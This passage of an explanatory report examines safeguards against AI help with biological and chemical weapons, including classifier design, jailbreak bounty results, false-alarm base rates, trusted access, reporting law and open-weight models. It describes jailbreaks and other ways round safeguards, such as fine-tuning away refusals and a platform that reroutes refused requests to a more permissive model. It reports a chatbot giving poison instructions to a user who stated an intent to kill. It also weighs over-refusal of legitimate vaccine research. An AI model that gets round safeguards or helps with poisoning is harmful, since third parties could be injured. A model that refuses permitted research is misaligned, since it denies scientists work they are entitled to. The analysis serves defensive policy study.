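A classifier trained on those examples alone might learn their wording instead of their meaning. The developers therefore translate and paraphrase the examples, rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, and have a model generate new attacks. They also add harmless conversations collected from contractors, so that the training data includes plenty of ordinary use.

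Finally, they fine-tune language models on the whole collection. The 2025 system had two classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the chatbot's output. To cover a new danger or permit something the filter wrongly blocks, Anthropic can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the chatbot.

### Stopping an answer partway

The input classifier scores a message before the chatbot replies. Scoring the output is harder, because chatbots display their answers as they write them, and holding each answer back until it was complete would delay every user. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

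The system cannot take back a decision to stop. What matters at token *t* is therefore the highest score so far:

max( s₁, s₂, …, sₜ )

If the threshold is 0.8 and the first four scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, the answer ends at the third token, even though the fourth score would have been low. Sharma and colleagues first train the classifier on its individual scores and gradually shift towards this running maximum, because starting with the maximum can make training unstable.

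A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also interrupts more harmless ones. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding set limits on false alarms.

### What the 2025 version achieved

Anthropic first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the 183 active participants spent about 4,720 hours on it, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. However, the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a usable product.

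The researchers traced one report of an apparent universal jailbreak to a software fault. The output classifier had correctly flagged the answers, but the code around it went on delivering up to 128 more tokens after each flag.

An improved version was much more practical. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports a test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. They succeeded 86% of the time against Claude with refusal training alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to distinguish from chance. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more computation. Sharma and colleagues note that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, the subject this version filtered.

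The 86% is high partly because the researchers had discarded prompts that could not get a harmful answer from an unprotected model. In a sample of prompts from the human red-teamers, most failed even without safeguards. About 16% succeeded, compared with 14% with refusal training, 2% with an input classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded chatbot to the public for a week, challenging people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, and soon added cash prizes. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent a combined 3,700 hours or so on it. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days. Four people then did, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, and the company paid the four a total of $55,000.

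Anthropic argues that the contest was easier than a real attack. An automated grader showed participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses once they appeared. A real attacker, however, would not have a seven-day limit.

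### Judging the whole exchange

Further testing exposed a design flaw. The output classifier checked answers without the user's message, and some answers look harmless unless they are read with the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate detectors with an exchange classifier. It scores the user's message first, then uses the whole conversation to score the answer in small batches as the chatbot writes it.

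The jailbreaks that got past the older system often also made the chatbot's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to Claude Opus 4 on a test of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The researchers find this only partly reassuring, because the gap between the two suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

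The exchange classifier increased the compute needed to run the filter by about 50%, because a larger model had to check the answers. The researchers then looked for ways to avoid running that model on every conversation.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so fully inspecting each one is wasteful. In a cascade, a small classifier screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one, which decides whether to block them. The first classifier can be oversensitive, because a false alarm at that stage uses only a little computing and the user never notices it. In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. The cascade, newer models and more efficient software together cut the filter's computing by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier alone.

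The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, which uses calculations the chatbot has already made. As a model processes each token, its successive layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

s = w · a + b

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant and *s* the score, which is higher when the activations resemble those from harmful exchanges. Calculating the score takes very little computing power. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

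Two changes to the training made the probe much more accurate. The first averages the score over 16 tokens, so that a single spike does not get a whole answer flagged. The second gives most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. This helps because the labels apply to entire exchanges. Suppose two conversations begin with the same innocent paragraph and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for the shared opening, since half of the examples that start this way are labelled harmful. With the new weighting, the probe can give the opening a low score and raise it when the conversation turns harmful.

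If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate exchange classifier scores the conversation too, and the system combines the results:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either part because the two tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a shorter account of the same system, adds that a model's internal activity is much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final answer. However, in the researchers' tests the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, a weakness that matters for medicine and biology.

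### What the new version costs users and the company

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, in which a company records what a new filter would do before relying on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of traffic, fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges the probe had sent on. Anthropic estimates that applying the filter to Claude Opus 4 would require roughly 1% more computing.

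The company describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is an increase in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, while the 0.05% is the share of all live traffic that the filter flagged, including any harmful requests. Cunningham and colleagues make a fairer comparison by rebuilding the older design, which had separate input and output classifiers, and measuring it alongside the new ones.

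| Design | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Serious failures per 100,000 red-team queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The final design's main improvement over the older one is its lower cost. On these figures, it also refuses about a third less often, though both intermediate designs refused even less.

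The improvement in security is less certain than it appears from the table, because serious failures were rare. Red-teamers found 13 in about 695,000 queries to the older design and one in about 198,000 queries to the final design. If the two designs were equally weak and every query were an independent attempt, chance would produce a gap at least this favourable to the final design about one time in seven. The designs also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed half of the questions along the way.

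### What "no universal jailbreak" meant

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak. The meaning of that result depends on how the researchers graded the attacks.

The participants tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each question, the researchers used answers from an unguarded model to draw up a checklist of the details a harmful answer would contain. An attack succeeded if its answer scored at least half as many points on the checklist as the unguarded model's. A universal jailbreak had to succeed on all eight, and no attack did.

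The researchers also counted "high-risk" vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that succeeded on more than five questions. They found one, after 30 hours of work. It did not succeed on all eight questions, so it must have succeeded on six or seven. The claim that there was no universal jailbreak therefore does not rule out an attack that obtained substantial answers to most of the forbidden questions. Attacks that worked on five or fewer questions do not appear in either count.

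Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a novice would need a long series of answers. Sharma and colleagues add that a novice could not tell a right answer from a wrong one. They illustrate the problem with a simple model in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting one at all *N* steps is 0.6 to the power *N*, or about 0.6% for ten steps. They present the model only as an illustration, because it treats the steps as independent and equally difficult. The falling odds also matter less to an attacker who can fill the gaps from a textbook or needs only one answer.

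The checklists are also an imperfect measure of danger. In the 2025 programme, the most successful participants mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading, and Sharma and colleagues think many of their high-scoring answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's. A failure on the checklist can therefore overstate the harm, although the researchers acknowledge that the grading could err in either direction.

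The search was also shorter than some earlier ones. Participants in the 2025 public contest had spent more than twice as long by the time one of them succeeded, although the later red-teamers had better information, including sample questions with their checklists, and could earn up to $35,000. When the cascade without a probe was tested, no attack submitted to the bounty programme got fully detailed answers to all the questions, but experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools. The UK's AI Security Institute had by then found one in every system it had tested. Anthropic's claim, made in January 2026, describes what a particular group of people had failed to find by then.

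### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate filter can be wrong about most of the exchanges it flags if harmful ones are rare enough. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. The false-alarm rate is Anthropic's figure, and the other numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
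|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 5,000 | about 9,994,900 | 9,999,900 |

The filter raises about 5,095 flags, and 95 of them are right, which is under 2%. In general, the share of flags that are right is

p · c / ( p · c + (1 − p) · f )

where *p* is the share of exchanges that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful exchanges the filter catches and *f* the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags. Statisticians call *p* the base rate. When it is this small, a better catch rate hardly changes the result. A filter that caught all 100 harmful exchanges would still be right about only 2% of its flags. Cutting false alarms to a tenth of their former number would raise the figure to 16%.

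A filter can also look more accurate in testing than in use because the base rate of attacks is different. In a red-teaming contest, nearly every exchange is an attack, so nearly every flag is correct. If the same filter were used on the general public's conversations with the same thresholds, most flags would be false alarms because attacks would be rare.

### What to do with a flag

For automatic blocking, a filter may be acceptable even if only 2% of the exchanges it blocks are dangerous. In the invented example, it interrupts one harmless exchange in 2,000, and most of those users lose a single answer. A company that fears a catastrophe could reasonably accept this to stop 95 of 100 dangerous exchanges. But the false alarms are spread unevenly, so a toxicologist might see several a day while people who ask about films will almost never see one.

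The same flags are a poor basis for punishing anyone. If the company closed an account after one flag, about 98% of the closures would be mistakes. It could ask people to review the flags first, but at five minutes each, 5,095 flags would take about 425 hours, or nearly 11 weeks of full-time work. The reviewers would find 95 harmful exchanges and read thousands of innocent conversations, some of them about people's health.

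Review is more manageable when it is limited to users who are flagged repeatedly. Suppose that in the same example each user has ten exchanges and ten users are responsible for all the harmful exchanges. If false alarms are random, about 11 of the million or so harmless users will get two or more flags, as will nearly all ten harmful users. A reviewer would then have about 21 accounts to examine, nearly half of them dangerous. In practice, false alarms are not random, because a nurse whose work sets off the filter once will probably set it off again. The list would therefore be longer and include many more professionals, so a reviewer would need to know something about each user as well as the number of flags.

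Repeated flags also help against a persistent attacker. Such an attacker would have an even chance of getting past this filter within 14 independent attempts, but each failed attempt would be flagged.

A company can also reduce the harm from each false alarm. When the biology filter on Claude Fable 5 flags a request, the system sends it to Claude Opus 5, a model less capable in biology, instead of refusing. Anthropic calls this a fallback in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A student who triggers the filter by mistake will usually still get an answer, which is better than the bare refusals some medical guardrails gave. An attacker may get an answer too, so the protection depends on the weaker model's own limits and safeguards.

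### How strict to make the filter

Developers have wide discretion over how much their filters block. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, including many that were almost certainly harmless. The company's tests had indicated that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic says it knew the broad filter would frustrate legitimate users, but that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

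It then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, took advice from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In August it announced that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its tests. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork should now trigger far fewer fallbacks, and doctors and nurses should get more help with clinical tasks. The figure counts every biology fallback, so it can't be used to work out what share of the remaining ones are mistakes.

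Commercial pressure pushes in the same direction. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gave the same 85% figure for medical and biology questions when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September. It described the interventions as a major complaint among developers. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that its users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions.

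Some of the blocking is intentional. After the August update, Fable 5 still handed over requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, which Anthropic considers dual use. The company acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research and plans to serve researchers in that field through trusted access. SecureBio's repeated tests in November showed that harmless biology questions can still go unanswered, although some of its harmless prompts are designed to fall close to the boundary.

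### OpenAI's filters

OpenAI also uses a check that takes little compute, followed by one that takes more. According to Cunningham and colleagues, who cite the company's 2025 documents on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, the first stage is a fast classifier that determines whether a conversation is about biology. Only conversations on such high-risk subjects go to a more thorough second stage. Anthropic's first stage checks for attempted jailbreaks on any subject. A topic filter has a simpler task, but it has to send all biology conversations to the second stage, including students' homework questions.

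OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra treats filters as a layer on top of the model's own refusals. Its jailbreak tests measure the model without the production safeguards. OpenAI says classifiers and other protections make it "much more difficult" for users to get harmful help from the finished product.

OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users whom the company's monitoring flags as potentially high risk. Another safeguard, "safety context", combines warning signs from several conversations, which could reveal a purpose that no single message shows. The base-rate problem applies here too, so most users flagged as high risk may be harmless, but refusing more of their requests is a milder consequence than closing their accounts.

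Filters and refusals can fail separately. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's next major system card, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the company adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks decline. Mowshowitz thinks this only partly solved the problem. A filter can also hide a model's failure to refuse. In SecureBio's pre-release tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, an early variant refused just 2.1% of the requests without its classifiers.

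SecureBio considers the model's own refusals important because a jailbreak might get past the classifiers, or OpenAI might switch them off for trusted users. Refusals also matter in open-weight models, which anyone can run without a filter.

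## Dual-use requests, account checks and reporting

If a virologist developing a vaccine and one in a secret weapons programme send the same request, neither refusal training nor a filter can distinguish them. To tell them apart, a company needs evidence about the user, such as where they work and what else they have asked for.

### When the text does not settle the matter

Some medical research requires scientists to make or handle something dangerous. They have to grow a pathogen to produce a live vaccine against it. Anthropic also cites captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure that came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Someone asking for help with either project would discuss pathogens or poisons in technical detail, and so would someone with worse intentions.

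Scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse of the company's Claude models, cites Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme. The programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom assumed they were doing basic or defensive work because nobody had told them the overall goal. A scientist in that position could sincerely give a chatbot the wrong purpose for a request.

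The text of a request does show harmful intent when the user states a plan to hurt someone. Anthropic considers open malice a common sign of an unsophisticated actor, since more capable ones make their requests look beneficial. This is somewhat reassuring for biological weapons, which take skill to make, but much less so for poisoning, which an unsophisticated person can attempt.

### What evidence about the account adds

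Verifying a user's identity makes them accountable and makes a ban harder to evade. An employer can confirm that the user works there and that a safety committee oversees the research. Knowing the institution can also increase suspicion, such as when civilian researchers plan to do their work at a military laboratory.

A company can also look for patterns across many conversations. In one non-biological case in Anthropic's report, a user in Russia was buying goods with both civilian and military uses. The individual requests, such as price quotes and supplier searches, looked mundane, but together they amounted to a procurement operation, probably for the Russian government and defence industry.

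How much a warning sign is worth depends on how much more common it is among harmful users than among harmless ones:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × ( frequency among harmful users ÷ frequency among harmless users )

The invented filter raised 95 correct flags and about 5,000 false ones, so only 2% were right. The company could then check the flagged accounts for false names. If false names are 20 times as common among the harmful users flagged as among the harmless ones, the odds that a flagged account with a false name is harmful rise from 95:5,000 to 1,900:5,000, and about 28% of those flags are right. A second sign that is 10 times as common among harmful users would raise the figure to about 79%.

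The second step works only if the two signs are independent. A scientist in a country where the company offers no service might give a false name and hide their location for the same harmless reason, and counting both would exaggerate the danger. Evidence can also lower the odds. Confirming that a user works at a vaccine laboratory makes an alarming question much less suspicious, which is the reasoning behind trusted access.

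### Five biological cases at Anthropic

The biological section of Anthropic's report, published on 10 September 2026, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support weapons development. The company says no other business had publicly shared such evidence about its own platform. It describes the users as working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm. None of them used Claude Fable or Claude Mythos, the company's most capable models.

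The first case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research on a mosquito-borne virus, which means altering the virus to give it new or stronger properties. This kind of research can help develop vaccines and treatments, but it can also make a pathogen more dangerous. The researchers appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute.

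The filter blocked every exchange connected with that request. Anthropic's staff then investigated and traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer its models. They banned the accounts and informed other AI companies and government authorities. The operator regained access within days, and Claude later helped edit write-ups of the same research.

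In the second case, a researcher was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. This knowledge could help health authorities recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also help someone create one. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks, all with two of Anthropic's weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical, with some data analysis and study design, and that a stronger model would have contributed substantially more.

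The filter did not intervene in the third case. A user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application, from the central hypothesis to the statistical plan, in about an hour. The application was for a state-associated laboratory that planned to study the family of viruses that includes smallpox and mpox. Its stated focus was weakening a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the traits the researchers wanted to remove.

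The last two cases involved toxins. One researcher was using animal venoms to look for painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. The other was redesigning several toxins for a national research programme, mostly with therapeutic aims. This researcher told Claude to keep some descriptions vague in progress reports. Either project could also have led to harmful compounds.

Both toxin projects went ahead largely unimpeded because Anthropic had designed the filter to keep novices from getting help with known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these users were experts working on new compounds. Anthropic eventually banned the users for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude, so it did not have to find that the research was harmful.

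In *Anthropic report*, Gounder (2026) overstates the filter's effect by crediting the company with voluntarily blocking five concerning chats. The filter blocked the work outright only in the first case.

Hiding one's location is weak evidence of a dangerous purpose. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company chose the five cases because they were unusual, and it does not interpret them as evidence that Claude is adding to an imminent biological threat. Outsiders cannot check this assessment because Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions to protect the scientists.

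Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. The cases are good evidence that a filter cannot sort dual-use research by intent, but weaker evidence that checking users would solve the problem. These users were real scientists, some backed by credible institutions, and a few might have passed the checks.

### The Wall Street Journal's account of ChatGPT users

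The people in Anthropic's cases were mostly specialists, unlike most of the hundreds who asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons in the summer of 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported on this second group on 25 July 2026, and OpenAI told the newspaper that most of their questions were about poisons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*).

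The newspaper's sources included current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies. They said ChatGPT patiently gave instructions that a high-school student could follow. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate".

The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that some of these users received step-by-step guides, whereas CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) gives the impression that all of them received workable answers. None of these accounts gives the number of accurate answers or establishes how many of the users meant to hurt anyone. Pearl reads the newspaper as describing real use, not authorised testing, but real users can include students, novelists and people testing the chatbot out of curiosity.

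In at least one case, the user's stated purpose was clear. *“부모 살해할 거야” 독극물 제조법 묻자 술술… AI의 섬뜩한 친절* (김, 2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper *Segye Ilbo*, describes someone who, early in 2026, declared an intention to kill and still received detailed instructions for making a poison. That declaration was reason enough to refuse without checking the user's employer, so the difficulty of judging dual-use requests does not explain this failure.

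OpenAI did not notify the authorities when it banned the users. It told the newspaper that it refers such questions to law enforcement when it considers them a credible, real-world danger. It also said that it designs its models to decline harmful requests, evaluates the models before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information.

The reply does not explain how OpenAI decides which threats are credible. Most of the hundreds of users may well have been harmless, and reporting all of them would have exposed many innocent people to investigation. But a banned user can still turn to another chatbot or a library, and if that person is dangerous, only a report gives the police a chance to intervene.

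The Decoder reports that OpenAI internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because the model could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees continued to find problematic answers after its release, yet OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because this could block health researchers.

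### What refusals cost researchers

The executives' concern was reasonable, although it also suited a company that wants people to use its product. Scientists who develop vaccines and treatments are among those most likely to trigger a biology filter, and delays to their work do the most harm during an outbreak.

In May 2026, a user in the online discussion *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk* reported that Claude answered questions about hantavirus, a virus people usually catch from rodents, but flagged the chat when the conversation turned to vaccine development. This single anonymous account does not show how often Claude flagged such questions. If the account is accurate, the filter interrupted the more obviously beneficial part of the conversation.

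*Same vaccine question, three AI models, different answers*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how a researcher responded to a call from Nigeria's federal government for Lassa fever vaccines by asking ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek for guidance on designing one. The essay accepts that safeguards are important but raises the questions of what happens when they also restrict work to prevent disease, and whether a model could recognise good intentions. A model cannot reliably recognise intentions from the text alone.

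If one company refuses too readily, legitimate researchers may move to a competitor with weaker safeguards. Patients lose nothing if the competitor's model is equally good, but the first company can no longer detect misuse among those users.

A simple comparison of costs explains why a company might nonetheless refuse a request that is almost certainly harmless. Refusing is the better choice when

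p · H > (1 − p) · B

Here *p* is the probability that an answer would contribute to harm, *H* is the size of that harm, and *B* is the benefit lost by refusing a harmless user. If *H* is a million times *B*, refusing makes sense whenever *p* is above about one in a million. Anthropic used this kind of reasoning to justify the broad biology filter it gave Fable 5 at launch.

The formula is hard to use because nobody knows *p* or *H* with any precision. A company may also underestimate *B*, since the people harmed by a delayed treatment are rarely its customers. But the formula does show why checking users can be useful. Suppose the probability of harm is one in 100,000 for an anonymous user and one in 10 million for a verified one. With the same million-to-one ratio, the company should refuse the anonymous user and help the verified one, even if their questions are identical.

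### How trusted access works

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer trusted access to users whose identity and purpose they have checked. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* describes a tier that lets vetted organisations use the company's main models for legitimate work in the life sciences. OpenAI requires applicants to provide extra information about their organisation and proposed uses so that it can distinguish well-governed users from those without a legitimate scientific need.

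OpenAI has a separate programme for GPT-Rosalind, a model it built for biology and drug discovery. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*, participating organisations must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit and have adequate governance, compliance and controls against abuse. They must also limit access to approved users working in secure, managed environments.

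When GPT‑Rosalind launched in April 2026, only qualified business customers in the United States could apply for access. OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide in September, according to its updated *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the company also sponsors access for vetted outside developers working on pandemic preparedness.

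Anthropic's equivalent, the Life Sciences Verification Program, gives professionals in the field access to Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards for biology. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* describes the programme as invitation-only, which would make it hard for an unknown laboratory to join.

Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a different check, for a plan that gives academic and nonprofit laboratories credits for using Claude. The company verifies the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the laboratory, and that person can then add colleagues. Vetting only the leader saves work, but it relies on the leader's judgement about the others. The plan does not lift the restrictions on Fable models, so biology and chemistry researchers remain limited to Opus-class models. Anthropic is working with the US government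 to give life scientists access to its more capable Mythos-class models.

These checks assess people and organisations more than individual questions. An organisation has a reputation to protect and can discipline an employee who misuses the model, and the AI company knows whom to contact when something looks wrong. The checks are less effective against an employee who abuses legitimate access or someone who steals an approved account. They might also fail against a programme like Biopreparat, whose scientists could have supplied honest applications and genuine credentials. Approved users therefore still need safeguards and monitoring, even if these are less strict than those for the public.

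### Privacy, fairness and small laboratories

Anthropic argues that safe access to advanced biology requires companies to keep some data as well as verify users, because they cannot monitor deleted conversations for patterns. Some customers pay for services that keep no record of their conversations, and they may have good reasons, such as protecting patients' information or an unpublished discovery.

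Anthropic's fifth case shows both sides of this conflict. The company notes that researchers inadvertently disclose secrets to Claude, and that these can help governments understand emerging threats. A drug company preparing a patent application could reasonably object to having its secrets seen in this way. A database of everyone who works with dangerous pathogens would itself be sensitive. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names from its report because identifying them could expose them to harm.

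A company could intrude less on users' privacy by keeping only flagged conversations, limiting who may read them and deleting them after a fixed period. But keeping only flagged conversations would make it harder to detect a project whose individual requests all look innocent, and detecting such projects is one of the main reasons for keeping records.

The fairness objection is that a large drug company can meet the requirements for GPT-Rosalind more easily than a three-person laboratory, because the company already employs compliance staff and manages secure computer systems. Independent researchers may have no institution to vouch for them. One commenter in the hantavirus discussion joked that only "Big Pharma" would be allowed to use a special biology version of Claude.

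Location adds to the inequality. Lassa fever mainly affects West Africa, so the scientists with the strongest reasons to work on a vaccine may be far from the companies that decide who is trustworthy. Opening GPT-Rosalind to organisations outside the United States removed one barrier, but a Nigerian laboratory would still have to convince an American company that its governance is adequate. Where a company offers no service, researchers have no legitimate way to apply.

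These are serious objections to how companies run trusted access, but abandoning it would not necessarily help small laboratories. If a company cannot verify users, it may withhold from everyone any capability it considers too dangerous for the public. Sponsorship can lower the cost for researchers with little money. Universities and public research funders could also vouch for small teams, so that each team does not need its own compliance department, but these institutions would have to accept some responsibility for the people they recommend.

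### What companies have to report

US federal law did not require OpenAI to tell anyone about the users in The Wall Street Journal's account. According to CybersecAsia, as of July 2026 no federal statute required AI companies to restrict or report questions about making weapons, or about plans that could threaten public safety. The companies set their own policies. Federal law does allow online services to share a user's messages with the authorities in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. It also requires them to report some other material, notably child sexual abuse imagery they discover.

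California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, usually within 15 days. The law defines these as severe events, such as a catastrophe that a model contributed to, or a death after a developer lost control of a model. A chatbot answering a user's question about poisons would not normally qualify.

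Two proposals in Congress would increase federal oversight. CybersecAsia reports that the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents to the authorities. These would include biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats, and the most serious cases would go to congressional leaders within 48 hours. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a system judged capable of causing catastrophic harm, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying.

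Neither proposal is mainly about reporting individual users. If ChatGPT gave hundreds of people dangerous answers, a report under the first bill might alert officials to a weakness in the model, provided the bill's definition of an incident covered it. Seven days would be a reasonable deadline for that purpose, but far too slow to stop someone who planned to poison a relative the next day. Stopping that person would require an urgent report about them to the police.

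A law requiring reports about users to the police would need a high threshold. Most of a filter's flags can be false alarms, so a duty to report every flag would send the police many innocent people's conversations. It could also discourage people from seeking urgent help, such as a parent whose child has swallowed something toxic. A narrower duty could apply only when a trained reviewer finds a specific, credible threat to someone's life. That duty would have covered the user who announced an intention to kill, provided the reviewer believed the threat, but probably not the many who only asked how a poison is made.

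Other proposals would apply before anyone misuses a model. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report growing calls for the US government to review new models and set safety standards, replacing the current voluntary consultations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, could conduct the reviews. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told them that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for severe national security risks.

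AI industry leaders have also signed a letter urging Congress to make suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen orders for sequences that could help create harmful pathogens. Because suppliers would check the order itself, screening could work even if the buyer had used a chatbot without safeguards. It would do little about ordinary poisons, which can be made without synthetic DNA.

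## Open-weight, older and copied models

Filters, account checks and bans protect only the service of the company that runs them. A user whom one company refuses can try another, and the platform for life scientists in the first of Anthropic's biological cases did this automatically. According to Anthropic, the platform's developers set it up to send requests to a competitor's more permissive model if Claude would refuse them.

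Some alternatives have no working safeguards. Anyone can download an open-weight model, older models often stay available with weaker protection, and a developer can copy a stronger model's abilities without its restrictions.

### What survives a download

Anyone with a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters and train it further, which may remove its refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undid even safeguards designed to resist tampering. A step is one update to the weights, and pre-training can take more than 100,000 steps.

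*Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, that people had explicitly trained to lack safeguards. That figure does not show how capable the models are or what their users do with them.

A company can fix a weakness in its own chatbot for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but it cannot recall the copies people already have.

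The danger depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. O'Brien and colleagues estimated the gap at 6 to 12 months in 2025, and Casper described it that November as a few months. If a company withholds some biological help at launch because its model is unusually capable, a model without safeguards may offer similar help within a year. Rambhatla, who directs a machine-learning laboratory at the University of Waterloo, says in the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that the potential consequences of removing safety features grow as models become more powerful.

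### Older models that stay available

Companies often keep older models running, partly because customers have built products on them. Anthropic argues that this matters less because older models are less able to help. The two that the bird flu researcher used, for example, cannot perform expert-level biology. The company gave its 2025 models less stringent safeguards because tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly showed that they could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research.

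The argument is convincing for experts, who gain little from a model that knows less than they do. It is weaker for novices, because Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would help them make known weapons. It hardly applies to poisoning or injuring one person.

A company can at least withdraw an old model that it hosts. The bird flu researcher had to switch to Claude Haiku 4.5 when Anthropic phased out Claude Sonnet 4. Nobody can withdraw an old open-weight model. It may also become more useful after its release if people train it further or connect it to better search tools. Tests done at its launch may then understate what it can do.

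### Models trained on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer uses a stronger "teacher" model to answer many prompts, then trains a "student" model to imitate the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when a developer covertly extracts another company's capabilities on an industrial scale.

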